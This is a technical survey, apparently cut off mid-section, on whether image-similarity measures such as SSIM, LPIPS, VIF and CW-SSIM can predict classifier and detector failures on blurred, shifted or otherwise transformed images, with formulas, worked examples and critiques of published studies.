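# Image-similarity measures as predictors of vision-model performance on transformed images

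## What similarity measures compute and what predicting performance means

An image-similarity measure is a function that takes two pictures and returns a number for how alike they are. Engineers developed the best-known ones to judge compressed photographs and video without asking a panel of viewers each time. Object-recognition programs often do worse on blurred, noisy or foggy pictures than on clean ones, and the same measures might help predict this drop in performance. A measure that falls when a picture has changed too much for a person may also fall when it has changed too much for a program.

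Suppose an engineer knows how well a car's object detector works on clear daylight photographs, but the car will also encounter fog, rain and a dirty lens. She can imitate each of these with a transformation, a defined change to an input image, usually with adjustable severity. She wants a score she can use to predict when the transformed images will make the detector fail. If she has labels for the original photographs, she does not strictly need a score, because the labels mostly carry over to the transformed copies and she can run the detector and count its mistakes. The score is useful only if it lets her infer something about conditions, images or detectors she has not tested.

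Which measures the engineer can use depends on whether she has the original image. Full-reference measures, such as SSIM, LPIPS and VIF, compare an altered image with its original, while no-reference measures score the altered image alone. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) also describes reduced-reference measures, which use only some features extracted from the original. In the laboratory she has the original because she made the altered copy from it, but on the road she has only the foggy frame. A full-reference score can therefore help her decide in which conditions to trust the detector, but she cannot use it to check individual frames as the car drives.

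### SSIM, LPIPS and VIF

The simplest full-reference measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Both can give nearly the same score to images of very different quality. Wang and colleagues showed this by altering a photograph of a boat in five ways, each tuned to a mean squared error of about 210. The measure they proposed instead, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is 0.99 for a uniform brightness shift, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for salt-and-pepper noise, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression.

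SSIM works on small windows. For a window $x$ in the original and the window $y$ at the same position in the altered image, it multiplies three comparisons:

$$l=1-\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad c=1-\frac{(\sigma_x-\sigma_y)^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. So $l$ compares brightness, $c$ compares contrast, and $s$ compares pattern: without its constant, $s$ is just the correlation between the pixels of the two windows. The constants keep the fractions stable where a window is nearly black or nearly flat. With $C_3=C_2/2$ the contrast and pattern terms merge into a single fraction, and the score of the window becomes

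$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=l\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

For 8-bit images, $C_1=(0.01\times255)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03\times255)^2$. An 11×11 window slides over the image, and the image's score is the unweighted average over all window positions. Identical images score 1, and the score can be negative where the pattern is reversed.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) collects cases where SSIM scores don't match what people see. The difference between a black image and one in which every pixel has the value 2 out of 255 is hard to see, yet it lowers SSIM's brightness term to about 0.62. The same two-step difference between near-white images leaves the term at practically 1. In night scenes, invisible changes in the dark areas can therefore lower the average score. Users of SSIM usually convert colour pictures to grey first, so two plainly different colours can score 0.99. The paper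 also cites Dosselman and Yang's finding that SSIM without its constants follows squared error closely when both use the same small windows ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1), which is a reason to doubt that SSIM works because it models perception. Because SSIM compares matching positions, a small shift can lower the score even when the scene is the same. CW-SSIM, a version computed on wavelet coefficients, tolerates small shifts and rotations.

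*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the internal activations of neural networks trained to classify photographs. Its measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), turns these activations into a distance in four steps.

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers, five in the case of the network AlexNet. Each layer gives a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel responds, roughly, to one kind of visual pattern.
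2. Scale every list to length 1, so that the mix of patterns counts and their overall strength does not.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in a layer, then add the layers together.

In symbols, with $\hat y^l$ and $\hat y^l_0$ for the scaled activations of the two images at layer $l$, $w_l$ for the weights, and $H_l\times W_l$ for the size of the grid:

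$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

In the simplest version of LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues left the network unchanged and fitted only the weights, 1,152 for AlexNet, so that the distances would reproduce people's choices between distorted patches. Identical images get an LPIPS of 0, and higher values mean the images are less alike, whereas higher SSIM values mean they are more alike.

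Visual information fidelity (VIF), which Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality*, proposed in 2006, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. The calculation splits the picture into wavelet subbands, components at a given scale and orientation. It then describes the alteration in each small region as a gain $g$ plus added noise of variance $\sigma_v^2$. Blur pushes $g$ below 1, and grain raises $\sigma_v^2$. A further noise term, $\sigma_n^2$, stands for the imperfection of human vision and applies to both pictures. For wavelet coefficients with signal variance $s^2$, a simplified form of the measure is

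$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2s^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\sum \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{s^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

The numerator is the information a viewer could extract from the altered image, and the denominator is the information the viewer could extract from the original. In Sheikh and Bovik's example, an altered image that yields 2.0 bits per pixel has kept almost all the information if the original yields 2.1 (a ratio of 0.95), but has lost most of it if the original yields 5.0 (0.40). Stretching the contrast without adding noise makes $g$ larger than 1 and can raise VIF above 1. The web page accompanying the paper shows a contrast-enhanced picture with a VIF of 1.10, a blurred one with 0.07 and a JPEG-compressed one with 0.10. Sheikh and Bovik interpret the 1.10 as better visual quality, but a detector trained on pictures of ordinary contrast may not benefit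 from the added contrast.

### The human judgements behind the scores

Wang and colleagues checked SSIM against ratings of 344 versions of 29 photographs, made with two kinds of compression. Between 13 and 25 viewers, mostly male students, rated each image on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". Sheikh and Bovik used 779 distorted images, also made from 29 photographs, which included white noise, blur and transmission errors as well as both kinds of compression. On that set, the rank agreement with viewers' ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for VIF, 0.91 for SSIM and 0.82 for PSNR.

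Zhang and colleagues gathered many more judgements, 484,000, on small patches of 64×64 pixels. In their main test, a person saw an original patch with two distorted versions and picked the closer one. In a second test, the person saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Because people sometimes disagree on the main test, a human judge would score 73.9% on average. Pixel error scored 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, AlexNet's activations without any fitting 68.9%, and LPIPS with fitted weights on AlexNet 69.8%. SSIM therefore lost the lead over pixel error that it had on the rated photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shifts and warps in their data, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

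None of these raters had to recognise what an image showed. Sheikh and Bovik's viewers, for instance, rated how visible and annoying the artefacts were. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) notes that designers generally calibrate both full-reference and no-reference measures to opinions of quality, and that raters need not judge what the picture contains. A viewer can find grain annoying and still easily spot a pedestrian in the image.

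### Measuring what the model gets right

A classifier gives each image one label, and its performance is usually measured by accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Scoring a detector is more complicated because it outputs any number of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and may miss objects.

Testers decide whether a reported box is right by comparing it with the box a human annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Under a common rule, a box is correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, and a second box on the same object counts as a mistake.

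Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a set of street pictures contains five cars and the detector reports six boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of the detector's confidence, highest first.

| Box | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
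| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 6 | no | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

With all six boxes, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.6. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole list by multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at that point and adding the results. Each newly found car increases recall by one fifth, so AP is $0.2\times1+0.2\times1+0.2\times0.75=0.55$. The two cars the detector missed add nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes, so an AP of 0.55 for cars and 0.35 for pedestrians gives an mAP of 0.45. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision curve and in the IoU threshold they use, so values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

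If the detector reports only two boxes when fog is added, and both are correct, precision doubles to 1.0, but recall and AP both drop to 0.4. An engineer who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that fog had improved detection.

### Three meanings of "predicts performance"

Researchers mostly use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, to compare a similarity score with performance. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's uses ranks instead of the values themselves, so it measures only how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises. Kendall's is the number of pairs of points that the two quantities put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (leaving ties aside).

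Suppose four test conditions have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the model's accuracy in them is 80%, 79%, 78% and 20%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1 because similarity and accuracy rank the conditions in the same order. The Pearson correlation is only 0.79 because accuracy barely changes over the first three conditions and then drops sharply in the fourth. Swapping the two middle accuracies lowers Spearman to 0.8 and Kendall to 0.67. LPIPS is higher when images are less alike, so a useful relation with accuracy gives a negative coefficient.

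For single images, the outcome is often either right or wrong, and the usual measure of how well similarity predicts it is AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image the model got right has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen image it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

These tools can test three different claims, which writers on the subject often treat as one. The weakest is that the score falls as one transformation grows stronger. As a set of photographs is blurred more, average SSIM falls and accuracy usually does too, so the two correlate. Squared error would also correlate with accuracy, and so would the blur setting itself, which is not a similarity measure.

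A more useful claim is that the score ranks different transformations by the harm they do, so that fog at an SSIM of 0.7 reduces the detector's performance more than noise at 0.8. The blurred and JPEG-compressed boat images have nearly equal SSIMs, 0.71 and 0.69, but nothing in the formula guarantees that both would reduce a detector's performance equally. Comparisons across types of distortion are less reliable even when the measures are used to predict human ratings. Wang and colleagues warn that many measures perform consistently on one original with one type of distortion but much worse across originals and types. Sheikh and Bovik found that for pictures of good to medium quality, a given VIF meant about the same rating whatever the distortion. For poor pictures, on which one would most expect a detector to fail, the relation depended on the type of distortion for all four measures they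 compared, including VIF.

The most demanding claim is per-image prediction, which means that an image's score predicts whether the model will err on that image. This claim can fail completely even when the weakest claim holds perfectly. In this invented example, a classifier names the main object in four photographs at three strengths of blur. Each cell gives the SSIM score and whether the label was right.

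| Photograph | Mild blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird, clear sky | 0.98, right | 0.96, wrong | 0.94, wrong |
| Distant kite, clear sky | 0.97, right | 0.93, right | 0.90, wrong |
| Lorry on gravel | 0.80, right | 0.60, right | 0.40, right |
| Bus before a hedge | 0.81, right | 0.63, right | 0.44, right |
| Average score; accuracy | 0.89; 100% | 0.78; 75% | 0.67; 50% |

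Across the three strengths of blur, the average score and the accuracy lie on a straight line, so the group-level correlation, which compares averages over sets of images, is exactly 1. Over the twelve single images, however, AUC is 0.26, well below guessing. Blur barely changes the clear sky that fills most of the windows in the bird picture. Because the score weights every window equally, it stays high even though the bird has blurred away. Gravel and leaves lose their texture, which lowers the score, but the lorry and the bus are large enough to stay recognizable. Rejecting every image that scores below 0.7 would discard four images that the classifier labelled correctly and keep all three of its errors.

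Drenkow and Unberath report both coefficients over groups and AUC over single images, and a high value of one does not replace the other.

### From a score to a threshold

A similarity threshold is the score below which the engineer treats an image, or a whole test condition, as unsafe for the model. If she bases the threshold on human vision, she assumes that the score tracks what people perceive, that the model is sensitive to the same changes as people, and that the relation holds for images, transformations and models other than those she used to establish it.

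The human ratings support the assumption about perception best for compression, noise and blur. But people rated image quality, and a safety threshold would need to be based on the point at which they stop recognising what an image shows.

Some indirect evidence supports the assumption that model and viewer are sensitive to the same changes. Zhang and colleagues compared networks and found that those better at classifying objects also tended to match human similarity judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation for detecting objects was 0.36. Both correlations describe differences between networks, so they do not show which altered images a given network gets wrong.

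Drenkow and Unberath put the same assumption in causal terms. The image determines the quality score, and the image and its true label together determine whether the model is right. These dependencies alone do not link the score to the model's success. Drenkow and Unberath argue that the two are linked if both depend on some common set of visual features, such as the sharpness of edges. Their formal result is that score and correctness are independent given the image. This does not show how the two vary together across images, which is what an engineer needs to know, because a labelled image and a fixed model already determine both. The condition about shared features is more useful, but it has to be tested experimentally for a given measure and model.

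A separate risk is that the relation between similarity and performance may not hold in new cases. A threshold that works for blur on one detector may be wrong for fog, night scenes or the detector's next version. The engineer can avoid relying on human vision by fitting the threshold to her own detector's recorded failures. But because the threshold is then based only on those failures, she has even less reason to expect it to hold for a different detector.

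## CW-SSIM and its use with image classifiers

SSIM is sensitive to small shifts, so an engineer using an SSIM threshold could reject a picture that looks unchanged. Wang and Simoncelli proposed complex wavelet structural similarity (CW-SSIM) in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain* (2005) to remove this weakness. Researchers have since built classifiers on CW-SSIM and used it to select training images, but neither use shows whether it can predict when a given classifier will fail.

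### Why SSIM falls when an image shifts

A row of fine stripes shows how a shift affects SSIM's pattern term, the correlation between pixels at the same position in two images. Two bright pixels followed by two dark ones can be written as +1, +1, −1, −1. Shifting the repeating row one pixel to the right gives −1, +1, +1, −1. The products of the paired pixels are −1, +1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0 and the window's SSIM is close to 0. After a two-pixel shift, every bright pixel lines up with a dark one and SSIM is close to −1, even though only the stripes' position has changed.

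Shifting an image lowers SSIM less for broad shapes than for fine texture, because most pixels in an area such as a large grey wall have a neighbour of nearly the same brightness. A photograph contains both, so its score usually falls only partially. In Wang and Simoncelli's test picture, a sideways shift lowered SSIM to 0.40, while JPEG compression that visibly damaged the picture lowered it only to 0.58.

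### Magnitude and phase

CW-SSIM compares the outputs of wavelet filters instead of pixels. A wavelet filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. At each position in the image it gives a number, which is large where the image contains stripes of about the same width and direction. A complex wavelet combines two such patches whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, and stores the two results as the real and imaginary parts of one complex number, the coefficient $c$. In one dimension the filter is

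$$w(u)=g(u)\,e^{j\omega_c u}$$

where $g$ is the smooth bump that makes the stripes fade out, $\omega_c$ is their frequency and $j$ is the imaginary unit.

The magnitude $|c|$ measures how strongly the stripes are present. The phase, an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, measures where they lie under the filter. Wang and Simoncelli argue that the structure of an edge or a texture lies mainly in the relative phases of neighbouring coefficients, and that adding the same angle to all these phases leaves the structure intact.

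To compare two pictures, they split each one into subbands with a steerable pyramid, a transform that produces one grid of complex coefficients for each scale and direction. A 7×7 window then slides over each subband. For the coefficients $c_{x,i}$ of the original and $c_{y,i}$ of the altered image in one window, the local score is

$$\tilde S(c_x,c_y)=\frac{2\left|\sum_i c_{x,i}\,c_{y,i}^{*}\right|+K}{\sum_i|c_{x,i}|^2+\sum_i|c_{y,i}|^2+K}$$

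This formula is SSIM's merged contrast and pattern term, rewritten for complex numbers. It has no brightness term because wavelet coefficients average to zero. The asterisk stands for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase, so each product $c_{x,i}c_{y,i}^{*}$ is an arrow whose direction is the difference between the two phases. The sum of the arrows is long if they all point the same way and shorter if they point in different directions, because they then partly cancel. The bars around the sum keep only its length, so a phase change common to all coefficients does not affect the score.

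The image's score is the average of the local scores over all windows and subbands, and it lies between 0 and 1. *Complex Wavelet Structural Similarity* (Sampat, Wang and colleagues, 2009) instead uses a weighted average, with bell-shaped weights whose standard deviation is a quarter of the image's size.

The local score is also the product of two factors:

$$\tilde S=\frac{2\sum_i|c_{x,i}||c_{y,i}|+K}{\sum_i|c_{x,i}|^2+\sum_i|c_{y,i}|^2+K}\cdot\frac{2\left|\sum_i c_{x,i}c_{y,i}^{*}\right|+K}{2\sum_i\left|c_{x,i}c_{y,i}^{*}\right|+K}$$

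The left factor depends only on the magnitudes and equals 1 when they match. The right factor equals 1 when every phase has changed by the same angle.

Suppose a window holds only four coefficients, all of magnitude 1 in the original, and $K$ is small enough to ignore.

| Change in the four coefficients | Length of the summed arrows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every phase changes by the same angle | 4 | 2×4/(4+4) = 1 |
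| Phases change by 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees | 2.83 | 2×2.83/(4+4) = 0.71 |
| Phases change by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| Every magnitude halves, phases stay the same | 2 | 2×2/(4+1) = 0.8 |

In the second row, two arrows point right and two point up, so their sum is the diagonal of a 2×2 square. Halving the contrast of the whole window lowers the score less than shifting half of its coefficients by a quarter of a cycle. Increasing the contrast by 10% lowers it only to 0.9955.

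A photographic negative turns every bright stripe dark, which changes every phase by 180 degrees. Because the formula discards the common direction, it still gives a photograph and its negative a score of exactly 1. But a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may well misclassify the negative.

### The constant K and other settings

In a clear sky or a blank wall, the coefficients are small and mostly camera noise, so their phases are arbitrary. $K$ limits how much these windows lower the overall score. If the squared magnitudes in a window add up to 0.01 in each image and the sum of coefficient products in the numerator is zero, the window scores 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 with $K=0.03$ and practically 0 with $K=10^{-12}$. In a window with strong edges, both values of $K$ give almost the same score.

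In *Complex Wavelet*, Raveendran, Singh and Kumar (2020) set $K$ to 0.03 for handwritten digits, and *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) set it to $10^{-12}$ for medical scans with pixel values from 0 to 255. Sampat and colleagues noticed no loss of performance when they varied $K$ slightly, but they recommend more careful tuning for noisy images. Since the coefficients also grow with the range of the pixel values, a CW-SSIM threshold is hard to reuse without knowing both $K$ and that range.

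A further limitation is that CW-SSIM, as *CatSIM* (2020) points out, is defined for black-and-white or greyscale images. Colour photographs would have to be converted to greyscale first, and the score would not reflect any colour change that leaves the grey values the same, even if the classifier relies on colour.

### Small shifts and large ones

Let $X(s,p)$ be the coefficient of the original at position $p$, from a filter stretched by a factor $s$, and let $Y(s,p)$ be the coefficient after the picture has shifted by $\Delta u$. Wang and Simoncelli show that for a small shift

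$$Y(s,p)\approx X(s,p)\,e^{j\omega_c\Delta u/s}$$

The exponent is the change of phase. It does not depend on the position $p$, so neighbouring coefficients in a subband all turn by about the same angle. A one-pixel shift is an eighth of a cycle, or 45 degrees, for stripes 8 pixels from crest to crest, and 22.5 degrees for stripes of 16 pixels. This difference between subbands does not lower CW-SSIM, because each window lies within a single subband. The fine stripes that brought SSIM down to 0 repeat every four pixels, so a one-pixel shift turns all their phases by 90 degrees and CW-SSIM stays at 1.

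The approximation holds when the picture moves by much less than the width of the bump $g$, because the filter still covers almost the same piece of the scene and only the position of the stripes under it has changed. If the picture moves by the full width of the bump, the filter covers a different piece, perhaps sky instead of the edge of a roof. The new magnitudes and phases then have no fixed relation to the old ones, so the arrows point in many directions and the score falls.

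Unrelated images can still have a CW-SSIM well above 0. If the phase changes of 49 coefficients were independent and random, the sum of 49 arrows of equal length would typically be about 7 times as long as one arrow, which gives a phase factor of about one seventh. Neighbouring filters also overlap, which makes their phases less independent and should keep the score higher.

Small rotations and changes of scale behave like shifts that vary from place to place. Rotating an image by 2 degrees moves a point 20 pixels from the centre by 0.7 pixels, and a point 120 pixels from the centre by 4.2 pixels. Within one small window the movement is nearly uniform, so the phases still change by about the same amount, but far from the centre the movement may be too large for the finer filters. Coarser filters cover more of the image and tolerate larger movements. Consistent with this, Sampat and colleagues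 found that CW-SSIM was most sensitive to movement when they used two levels of the pyramid, and more tolerant when they used more, up to six.

### The founding tests

Wang and Simoncelli altered one photograph in several ways and scored each version. They tuned the first six alterations in the table to nearly the same mean squared error.

| Alteration | Mean squared error | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
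| Brightness shift | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 313 | 0.730 | 0.811 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Zooming out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Anticlockwise rotation | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |

SSIM scores the shifted picture lower than every other version, while CW-SSIM scores it higher than the noisy, compressed and blurred ones. CW-SSIM's ranking matches how the pictures look, but this is a demonstration on a single photograph, and neither founding paper includes viewer ratings of altered photographs.

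Wang and Simoncelli also tested CW-SSIM on pattern matching. They drew ten digits as 32×32 templates and made 2,430 distorted copies by shifting, scaling, rotating and blurring them, then assigned each copy to the template with the best similarity score. This gave the right digit for 97.7% of the copies with CW-SSIM, but for fewer than 60% with either mean squared error or SSIM. Most of these distortions were ones CW-SSIM was designed to tolerate, and Wang and Simoncelli describe the experiment as a simple test of similarity measures, not a full test of digit recognition.

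Sampat and colleagues used a simple line drawing to test how well CW-SSIM tolerates rotations and shifts. They compared it with the Dice index, which measures how much the drawn pixels overlap, and with the pixel correspondence metric (PCM), which searches the neighbourhood of each pixel for a match. Dice was 0 for every rotation above 1.6 degrees. PCM was 0.67 at 2 degrees and 0.13 at 4 degrees. CW-SSIM was the same at both angles and constant for shifts of up to 7 pixels.

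Sampat and colleagues write that they wanted a measure that is insensitive to small movements but gives a lower score when movement is extreme. Over the range they tested, CW-SSIM scores changed little with movement. This is useful for matching poorly aligned drawings, but it is a handicap for predicting performance, because a score that does not change between 2 and 4 degrees cannot track any change in a model's accuracy between those angles.

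Sampat and colleagues also tested CW-SSIM on a public collection in which several people had drawn the boundaries of objects in each of 100 photographs. CW-SSIM separated pairs of drawings of the same photograph from pairs of drawings of different photographs with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.975 and 0.978 for two measures that match nearby edge points and 0.808 for mean squared error. In another test, radiologists traced 12 breast tumours. One would expect a radiologist's tracing to match her own earlier tracing more closely than a colleague's. CW-SSIM and Dice gave that result for 9 of the 12 tumours, and PCM for 8. In a set of 360 scans of 12 people, CW-SSIM also identified people from depth maps of their faces significantly better than three other measures.

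At the end of their paper, Sampat and colleagues give an example of how CW-SSIM scores could be interpreted, with scores below 0.6 meaning that two images are different and scores above 0.9 meaning that they are highly similar. They leave the actual calibration to later work. These thresholds describe how alike two images are, and Sampat and colleagues did not derive them from human or machine recognition errors.

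### CW-SSIM as the basis of a classifier

CW-SSIM, which can match distorted digits to templates, can also classify real handwriting. Wang, Fan and Wang (2010) tested it on MNIST in *A Simple CW-SSIM Kernel-based Nearest Neighbor Method for Handwritten Digit Classification*. MNIST is a standard collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The method compares each test digit with every training digit and copies the label of the most similar one. It misclassified 2.18% of the test digits.

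Classifying each test digit by a vote among its five most similar training images, weighted by their CW-SSIM scores, reduced the error to 1.73%. Reducing the weights further for lower-ranked images brought it down to 1.62%. Wang, Fan and Wang used the test errors to choose the rate of this reduction, so 1.62% is probably slightly too low. They also noticed that some atypical training digits were matched to test digits of the wrong class, and suggested removing those training digits.

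In *Image classification based on complex wavelet structural similarity*, Rehman, Gao and colleagues (2012) show that much of this success depends on the measure. The same nearest-neighbour method misclassified 2.18% of the test digits with CW-SSIM and 6.92% with mean squared error. With only 2,000 training images, the error rates were 5.72% and 12.57%, respectively.

Comparing every new digit with 60,000 others is slow, so Rehman and colleagues developed a method that needs far fewer comparisons:

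1. Choose one training image as a template, the one most similar on average to all the others.
2. Find the training image that is least similar to its closest template. If even that image has a CW-SSIM above a preset threshold, stop. Otherwise make it a new template, regroup the training images around their closest templates and pick the most representative image of each group again.
3. Describe every image by the list of its CW-SSIM scores against all the templates.
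4. Train a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between classes, on these lists.

With the full training set, this method misclassified 1.91% of the test digits and took 99.6% less time than the nearest-neighbour method. The same method with mean squared error misclassified 4.16%. With only 38 templates, accuracy was about 95%. A version with a better way of choosing templates was trained on 400 photographs from the Olivetti face collection and tested on another 500. It misclassified 2.8%, compared with 20.3% for mean squared error. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that other systems were already more accurate on MNIST, though these usually used more image preprocessing or more complicated training.

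The threshold in step 2 is a CW-SSIM cut-off that controls how many templates the program keeps, not which images are safe to classify. One of Rehman and colleagues' illustrations also shows how poorly a cut-off can transfer. They compare a digit with seven others. The one correct match has a CW-SSIM of 0.55, and the six wrong ones score between 0.17 and 0.37. The correct digit is easy to pick out, but all seven pairs would count as different on the scale Sampat and colleagues suggested.

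These error rates measure whether two images of the same digit are usually more alike than images of different digits. An engineer who wants to predict failures would instead compare an altered image with its own original, for a classifier that does not use CW-SSIM. A neural network may rely on features that CW-SSIM ignores and misread images that CW-SSIM matches correctly.

### CW-SSIM as a filter for training images

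Raveendran and colleagues used CW-SSIM alongside a separate neural network. Programmers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images. For handwriting, a popular alteration is elastic deformation, which moves each pixel by a small random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. The result looks like the same digit in shakier handwriting. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the deformation. Sometimes the deformation makes a digit unreadable to a person, and a network trained on such copies learns from wrong examples.

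Raveendran and colleagues therefore computed the CW-SSIM between each digit and its deformed copy, and added the copy to the training set only if the score exceeded a cut-off. They call the cut-off "Threshold s" but don't report its value or how they chose it, so readers can't reuse it or check whether they tuned it on the test digits.

The experiment covered 17 strengths of deformation, with 30 runs at each. For a small convolutional network, the best result came at $\alpha=8.5$, where the test error was 0.42% with the filter and 0.86% without, a difference of 44 errors on 10,000 test digits. Both numbers come from columns labelled "highest", which apparently means the most accurate run. In these runs, the filter reduced the error at all 17 strengths, by 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points. But the best of 30 runs is partly luck, and the table contains no average for the unfiltered network. The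 filtered network's average error was lower than the unfiltered network's "highest" result at 11 strengths, equal at one and higher at five.

Raveendran and colleagues report averages for a support vector machine with and without the filter. The filter lowered the error at 12 of the 17 deformation strengths. The largest drop was at $\alpha=4.5$, from 15.76% to 13.29%. From $\alpha=6$ upwards, the filter never changed the error by more than one percentage point, and in five cases it raised the error slightly. If the filter worked by removing unreadable digits, it should help most where the deformation is strongest, because such digits are most common there.

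Raveendran and colleagues also did not compare CW-SSIM with simpler ways of filtering the copies, such as discarding the same number at random or discarding those whose pixels had moved furthest. The improvement may therefore come from training on fewer or milder deformations, and CW-SSIM may have contributed little.

Even a convincing gain would not show that CW-SSIM predicts errors. Raveendran and colleagues used the scores to choose which images to train the network on, then tested it on ordinary, undeformed digits that had no CW-SSIM score. They could have tested prediction by running an already trained network on both the rejected and accepted copies and checking whether it misclassified the rejected ones more often.

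### What a direct test would have to measure

Searches for a study that compares CW-SSIM with a classifier's accuracy or a detector's precision found none. The closest work uses other measures. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, compare ten measures, including SSIM and LPIPS but not CW-SSIM, with the performance of an object detector and of a program that labels every pixel of a street scene. Their design would also suit CW-SSIM. For an original $I_r$, an altered image $I_d$ and a model $M$, they define the loss of performance as

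$$\Delta P=P(M,I_r)-P(M,I_d)$$

and ask which measure of the difference between $I_r$ and $I_d$ best predicts $\Delta P$. Some of their altered images are computer-generated copies of real street scenes. If such copies do not line up exactly with the originals, CW-SSIM might have an advantage over SSIM there.

Steinhauser and colleagues treat the model's output on the original image as the truth, so they measure whether the model stays consistent. To measure mistakes, an engineer would need true labels, because a model can be consistently wrong. She would apply several transformations at several strengths to labelled images, then record each altered image's CW-SSIM score and whether a trained classifier that does not use CW-SSIM got it right. She would also have to report the range of pixel values, the scales and directions of the filters, and $K$, since all of them can change the score.

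She could use these records to calculate the group-level correlation within each transformation, the ranking of transformations by harm, and the AUC for single images. She would need the same figures for SSIM, LPIPS, and the strength of the transformation to see whether CW-SSIM adds anything.

Shifting or rotating a picture leaves empty areas at its edges, which can affect both the similarity score and the classifier, so the evaluator should crop both versions to the area they share. With a detector, the evaluator must also move the annotated boxes. Otherwise, if a 100×100-pixel object shifts sideways by 34 pixels and the detector follows it perfectly, the IoU with the old box is 0.49, and the detection counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5.

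The most informative transformations are those the measures rank differently. For Wang and Simoncelli's photograph, SSIM ranks the shift as the most severe change, followed by JPEG compression and then blur, while CW-SSIM gives the reverse order. If a classifier's accuracy on many photographs altered in these ways fell most under blur and least under the shift, CW-SSIM's ranking would be correct and SSIM's would be backwards. If accuracy fell most under the shift, CW-SSIM's tolerance of shifts would lead an engineer to miss those failures.

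## Shifts, rotations and scaling

People begin to notice that a photograph has been rotated at about 3.6 degrees, but SSIM reaches the level of a just-visible distortion at about 0.15 degrees. Four classifiers in a 2022 test lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at 5 degrees and between 5 and 7.5 points at 25 degrees. An SSIM threshold set at that just-visible level would therefore exclude many rotated images that look unchanged to people and that classifiers still handle well.

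### When people and measures register a change

*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) compares human vision with SSIM, LPIPS, plain pixel error, DISTS, PerceptNet and PIM, but not with CW-SSIM. DISTS makes SSIM-like comparisons between a neural network's internal activations. PerceptNet is a network modelled on the early stages of human vision, and PIM is a network trained on closely spaced video frames.

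They shifted, rotated and scaled 250 images from each of four collections, and also changed the colour of the lighting. The six measures use different units, so the comparison took several steps:

1. For each measure, they averaged the distance between originals and altered copies at every strength of a change, such as every angle of rotation.
2. They converted this distance $d$ to a common scale from 0 to 1 with the formula $D=a\,d^{\,b}$, choosing $a$ and $b$ for each measure so that $D$ fitted viewers' ratings of a public set of distorted photographs.
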